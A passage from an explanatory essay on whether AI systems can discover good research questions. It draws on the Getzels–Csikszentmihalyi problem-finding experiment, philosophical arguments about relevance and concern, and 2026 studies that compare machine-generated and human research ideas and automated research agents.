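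A prediction of what people prefer may also be a poor guide to what matters. In the 2026 predictor's training data, a statement such as "torture is wrong" appears as something a particular person said, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor is not guaranteed to reach moral truth. It could still connect an unfamiliar danger with a familiar concern. If someone cares about skin cancer but has never heard of the ozone layer, the predictor could infer that they would want to know about a hole in it. It is less clear how the predictor would recognise a question whose importance rests on something nobody yet cares about, and philosophers disagree about whether doing so requires having concerns of one's own.

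Small errors in the model of human preferences also matter more when the system has many questions to choose from. The question it ranks highest out of a million will often be one whose value it has overestimated. People could reduce this risk by reading the top 20 questions, with the assumed costs listed beside each, and choosing for themselves. A resident who thought £10 billion was too low a cost for a drowned town could then correct the figure before anyone decided which study to fund.

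## Whether finding problems takes concerns of one's own

Scientist AI would rank questions by predicting what people care about. Knowing how people find good questions themselves helps in judging whether that could work. In the 1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied this by watching students draw at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago, and they published a book on the study, *The Creative Vision*, in 1976.

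### Thirty-one still lifes

Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. In a presented problem, such as a textbook sum, people already know the question, the method and what a correct answer looks like. In a discovered problem, somebody has to work out all three. People who use an oracle have to work out at least the question themselves.

Csikszentmihalyi (2014), in *The Systems Model of Creativity*, reprints the pair's 1971 report on the experiment. They laid out 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a polished gear shift and a velvet hat. Each of 31 male students arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table and drew them, while an observer took notes and photographs.

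Photographs taken every three minutes showed how each drawing developed, which was one of about a dozen measures of how far a student was still discovering his problem as he worked. In some drawings, the first charcoal strokes already contained the structure of the finished work, while others ended up looking nothing like they had at the beginning. Sawyer reports in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that about half the students settled on an arrangement quickly, while the others kept handling the objects, rearranging them and starting again.

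Five artists and critics scored the drawings from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall value, without knowing who had drawn them. Students who explored more before settling on a composition tended to produce more original drawings, but not better crafted ones. Finding a good problem and executing the work well therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

The judges agreed only weakly. The correlation between two judges' scores for originality was about 0.31. Averaging the scores of *k* judges gives a reliability of

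$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

where *r* is the correlation between any two of them. With five judges this comes to 0.69, which is good enough to compare groups of drawings. One judge alone would have been a poor guide to which drawing was the most original. If experts disagree as much about research questions, a team should not leave the choice of questions to one person.

Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students. According to Sawyer, eight of the 11 who had done the least problem finding had left art altogether. HKU's *Problem finding in art* reports that about half of the whole group had stopped, though it gives the number traced as 31. If 13 or 14 of the 27 had left, at least eight of them would be among those 11 students by chance about 4 to 8 per cent of the time. The link between problem finding and later careers is therefore plausible but not firmly established.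 HKU adds that in 1985 Moore found the same pattern among middle-school pupils who were writing instead of drawing.

Accounts of the experiment also differ on whether the students had a time limit. Sawyer writes that they had one hour and that some explored for 50 minutes, which would mean they drew better with far less time to draw. According to the 1971 report, there was no time limit. In that case, some of the explorers may have drawn better simply because they worked longer or cared more about the task.

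### Herbert Simon's objection

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon doubted that problem finding was a separate ability. He had written programs that rediscovered scientific laws from data in minutes, and he concluded that creativity was just fast problem solving.

Kepler's third law shows how such a program can succeed. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 years to orbit it. A program that tries small powers of these two numbers will soon find that the cube of the distance (5.2³ ≈ 140.6) matches the square of the time (11.86² ≈ 140.7). It can then confirm the rule with data from other planets.

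Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. Simon gave the program the right data and a method for analysing them, whereas the original scientists had to decide which data they needed. Somebody first had to think of comparing a planet's distance with its period rather than its brightness or number of moons.

This is a fair criticism of those programs, but it does not prove that a machine could never choose the data. A program could take 1,000 columns of measurements and test all 499,500 pairs for a relationship. If its test gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, it would report about 5,000 relationships that were due to chance, along with the real ones. Most of the real ones would be dull, as with machine-made conjectures in mathematics. The program would then need a way to tell which of them anyone should care about.

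Csikszentmihalyi came to think that creativity depends on the critics and colleagues who decide what counts as good work, as well as on a person's ability. Eighteen years after graduation, some of the most promising students were selling property or running a plumbing business. The women in the wider study had outscored the men on creativity tests, yet none of them was known as an artist, while at least half a dozen men were becoming established. edCircuit reports that the problem finders were still the more successful group after about 18 years, so their approach may have helped those whose work was considered. Similarly, a good question achieves nothing if the people who control an oracle refuse to ask it.

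### The argument from concern

One student in the experiment chose the grapes because his uncle had a vineyard in Michigan, where the student had spent many summers. His drawing began with something that mattered to him, and some philosophers think all real questions begin this way.

Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people see what is relevant in a situation because they have bodies, needs and projects, and that programmers cannot replace these with a list of facts. John Haugeland later said more simply that the trouble with AI is that computers do not care about anything.

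Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, ground the argument in biology by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a game of chess, all the objects and rules are defined in advance. Living things inhabit a large world, where useful clues are scarce and ambiguous and there is no clear limit to what might matter. Before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to define the problem by picking out what is relevant in a vague situation.

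What is relevant depends on the organism. A paramecium, a single-celled creature, has to drill through water that is as thick as syrup at its scale, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness and has to deal with the water's flow instead.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an organism can have its own goals because it has to keep itself alive, and that things are good or bad for it because it can die. A program has only the purposes that people give it, in a world that people have defined, so in their view it never faces the problem of relevance. By this argument, an oracle can answer questions but not originate them, because questions arise from what matters and nothing matters to a program.

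Csikszentmihalyi's life seems to support this. During the Second World War he lost two half-brothers, his grandfather and an aunt. Afterwards he wanted to know how the war had happened and how people could prevent another one, and this led him to psychology. He probably would not have pursued these questions so persistently without those losses.

But he also recalls that few of the adults around him asked it, although they had lived through the same war, so having something at stake was not enough to make them ask. Jaeger and colleagues believe that even bacteria can pick out what is relevant to them, but bacteria do not come up with research problems. Even if their argument is right, it identifies something a questioner needs but does not explain most of the skill.

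Opponents of Jaeger and colleagues think the behaviour of living things is itself a complicated kind of computation, so there is no sharp boundary between organisms and machines. Jaeger and colleagues answer that simulating a process is different from carrying it out. This reply is strong for digestion, since a simulated stomach digests no food, but much weaker for questions, because a question is useful to whoever reads it. If a program generates the question of why patients on one ward recover slowly, the staff can investigate, whether or not anything matters to the program.

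### Questions on someone else's behalf

The argument could mean that a system without concerns of its own cannot produce good questions, or that it can produce them only by borrowing concerns from people. Those who hold the view often switch between these claims, but only the first would rule out a useful machine questioner.

A nurse might notice that patients on her ward recover too slowly, but a program that compared recovery times across every ward might detect it sooner. The program would raise the question because the hospital had told it that long stays were bad. The question would be just as useful to the patients and staff, even though the concern was theirs and not the program's.

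People also take on the concerns of others. An engineer may study flood defences for a town she has never visited. A defender of the argument could reply that she understands the residents' fears because she has a home of her own to lose, and that may well be true. But the town needs her to identify the right dangers, and a system that did so in another way would serve the residents just as well.

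A program that borrows people's concerns is less effective at finding problems when people have described those concerns incompletely. A program told only to shorten hospital stays might never examine why patients who go home on time stop taking their medicine. Staff could add this problem to its instructions only after someone had noticed it. A program that also read patients' letters and complaints would probably miss fewer problems.

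Concerns also change. Csikszentmihalyi points out that nineteenth-century experts preferred academic painters to the Impressionists. A system that accurately predicted their preferences would have recommended more academic painting. A machine that relies on people's current concerns is likely to do worst on questions whose importance people will recognise only later. Most committees would have the same weakness, but a person with an unusual concern can sometimes pursue it without a committee's approval.

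### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Researchers can test whether machines produce good questions by comparing machine ideas with people's. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 natural language processing researchers wrote ideas or reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The reviewers rated the machine's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

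The machine found its ideas largely by generating many of them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it drew on published papers, wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. People chose the seven topics, such as social bias and mathematics. Within each topic, the machine chose both the problem and the method, so it did some of the problem finding.

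In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one of the ideas to carry out, from topics they preferred. The machine had produced 24 of these ideas and people had produced 19. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on experiments and wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

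| Score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Machine ideas, on paper | Machine ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The machine's ideas at first scored higher than the human ideas on every measure, but their scores then fell significantly more and ended up lower. With only 43 projects, however, the final differences were small enough to be due to chance.

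The experiment also showed that experts judge ideas poorly in advance. In most cases, an idea's scores on paper had little to do with its scores afterwards. Among the machine's ideas, the ones that had most excited reviewers tended to turn out less exciting. The machine had selected ideas that looked good on paper, which probably made the disappointment worse. If this applies more widely, people who choose from a machine's top 20 questions may not choose well.

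Si and colleagues did not let participants substantially change the method they received. This made the comparison fair, but it left little room for ideas to develop during the work, whereas the art students who produced the most original work had let the problem change as they drew. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* identifies building a system that uses experimental results to improve its ideas as an open task.

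These results do not support the claim that machines cannot produce good questions, at least when people supply the topic. The machine's ideas scored a poor 3.41 overall, but the human ideas scored only 3.97. The machine was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest.

Average scores can also hide a lack of variety. A team gains little from 100 good ideas if they are all versions of the same one, so *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the range of machine ideas with the range in papers written by people. It also cites earlier work that found AI reviewers focus on technical correctness and pay less attention to novelty than experts do. An AI that selected its own questions might therefore overlook the most unusual ones.

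### Free to choose the method

By 2026, researchers could test agents that carried out whole projects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in smaller AI models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and revealing private information.

The machine chose only the method. People chose the faults, the tests for each fault and the way of combining the results. For each test, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the agent had closed:

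$$\text{share closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

They then took the geometric mean of these shares. An agent that closed 40, 40 and 10 per cent of the gap on three tests would get 25 per cent, not the ordinary average of 30. An agent that made no progress on one of the tests would get zero. The agents did not help decide that improving evenly across the tests was better than a large gain on one.

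Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. On all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues made a fairer comparison, running 30 trials with agents that started with a human idea and 30 with agents that chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores, so human advice on how to begin made no measurable difference once people had fixed the problem and the scoring.

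The agents tended to repeat themselves. Of their methods for addressing the habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent used the same basic technique. Chen and colleagues then ran agents that could only try methods another AI considered novel. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The new winner scored at least as well as the old one on the target tests but worse on a broader test of behaviour. For a different fault, the same rule produced a method that did much better on the broader test. The lack of variety was therefore partly a habit that people could change, though more novel methods were not always better.

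These agents could work only on faults that had tests, and Chen and colleagues expect this to be a problem with new or rare faults. They suggest training a forecaster on the faults of earlier models to predict which faults the next model will have. The forecaster would do some of the problem finding, using people's past decisions about what counts as a fault.

### Answering an open research question

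Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, left more of the work to an AI agent. They found researchers with two papers not yet public and gave the agent the question behind each paper, with no hint about how to answer it. One question was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. Here too people chose the problem, but the agent chose the hypotheses, experiments and methods.

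The agent, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who had posed the questions graded its papers as they would for a leading conference. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agent's main difficulty was that it gave up on good hypotheses too soon. The hypotheses themselves were similar to the researchers' own early ideas. For one paper it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after about five hours. It spent less than half of its $3,000 on either paper, even though neither paper met its own standard.

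The agent also had AI tools review its drafts. The tools identified many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agent treated all the comments as similarly important and usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

We would expect this if the argument from concern were right, because the agent had the relevant facts but could not tell which ones mattered. But Kirgis's collaborators offer more ordinary explanations, though they disagree about whether the agent lacked creativity, showed poor judgement or became stuck on an early conclusion. Better training might correct any of these without giving the agent something of its own to lose. AI reviews could perhaps provide that training, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

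Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models.

### Who sets the priorities at OpenAI

AI companies could let their systems choose research problems in everyday work. OpenAI, which has published data on this, stated in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. So people choose the main problems, though agents may choose the method for their part of the work.

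OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share, but OpenAI measured this in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. A recommendation to drop one project and start another might take 200 tokens, while the code for the new project takes 200,000. If researchers followed the recommendation, the agent would have greatly influenced the company's priorities, even though planning made up only about 0.1 per cent of its output.

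OpenAI's statement also describes who makes the decisions, not what the agents can do. The company may reserve these choices for people because agents make them badly, or because it wants people to stay in control. It also intends to keep its planned automated researcher, due by March 2028, under human supervision.

None of these studies from 2026 compared problems chosen by a machine with problems chosen by people. A hospital could do this fairly directly by giving a program and a group of nurses the same records and asking each for a list of things worth investigating. Another team would investigate them all without knowing who had suggested which, and count how many led to an improvement.

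Such a test would take a lot of work. Suppose 30 per cent of the nurses' suggestions and 15 per cent of the program's were worth following up. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the hospital would need about 120 suggestions from each. At one week per suggestion, a single investigator would need more than four and a half years to investigate them all.
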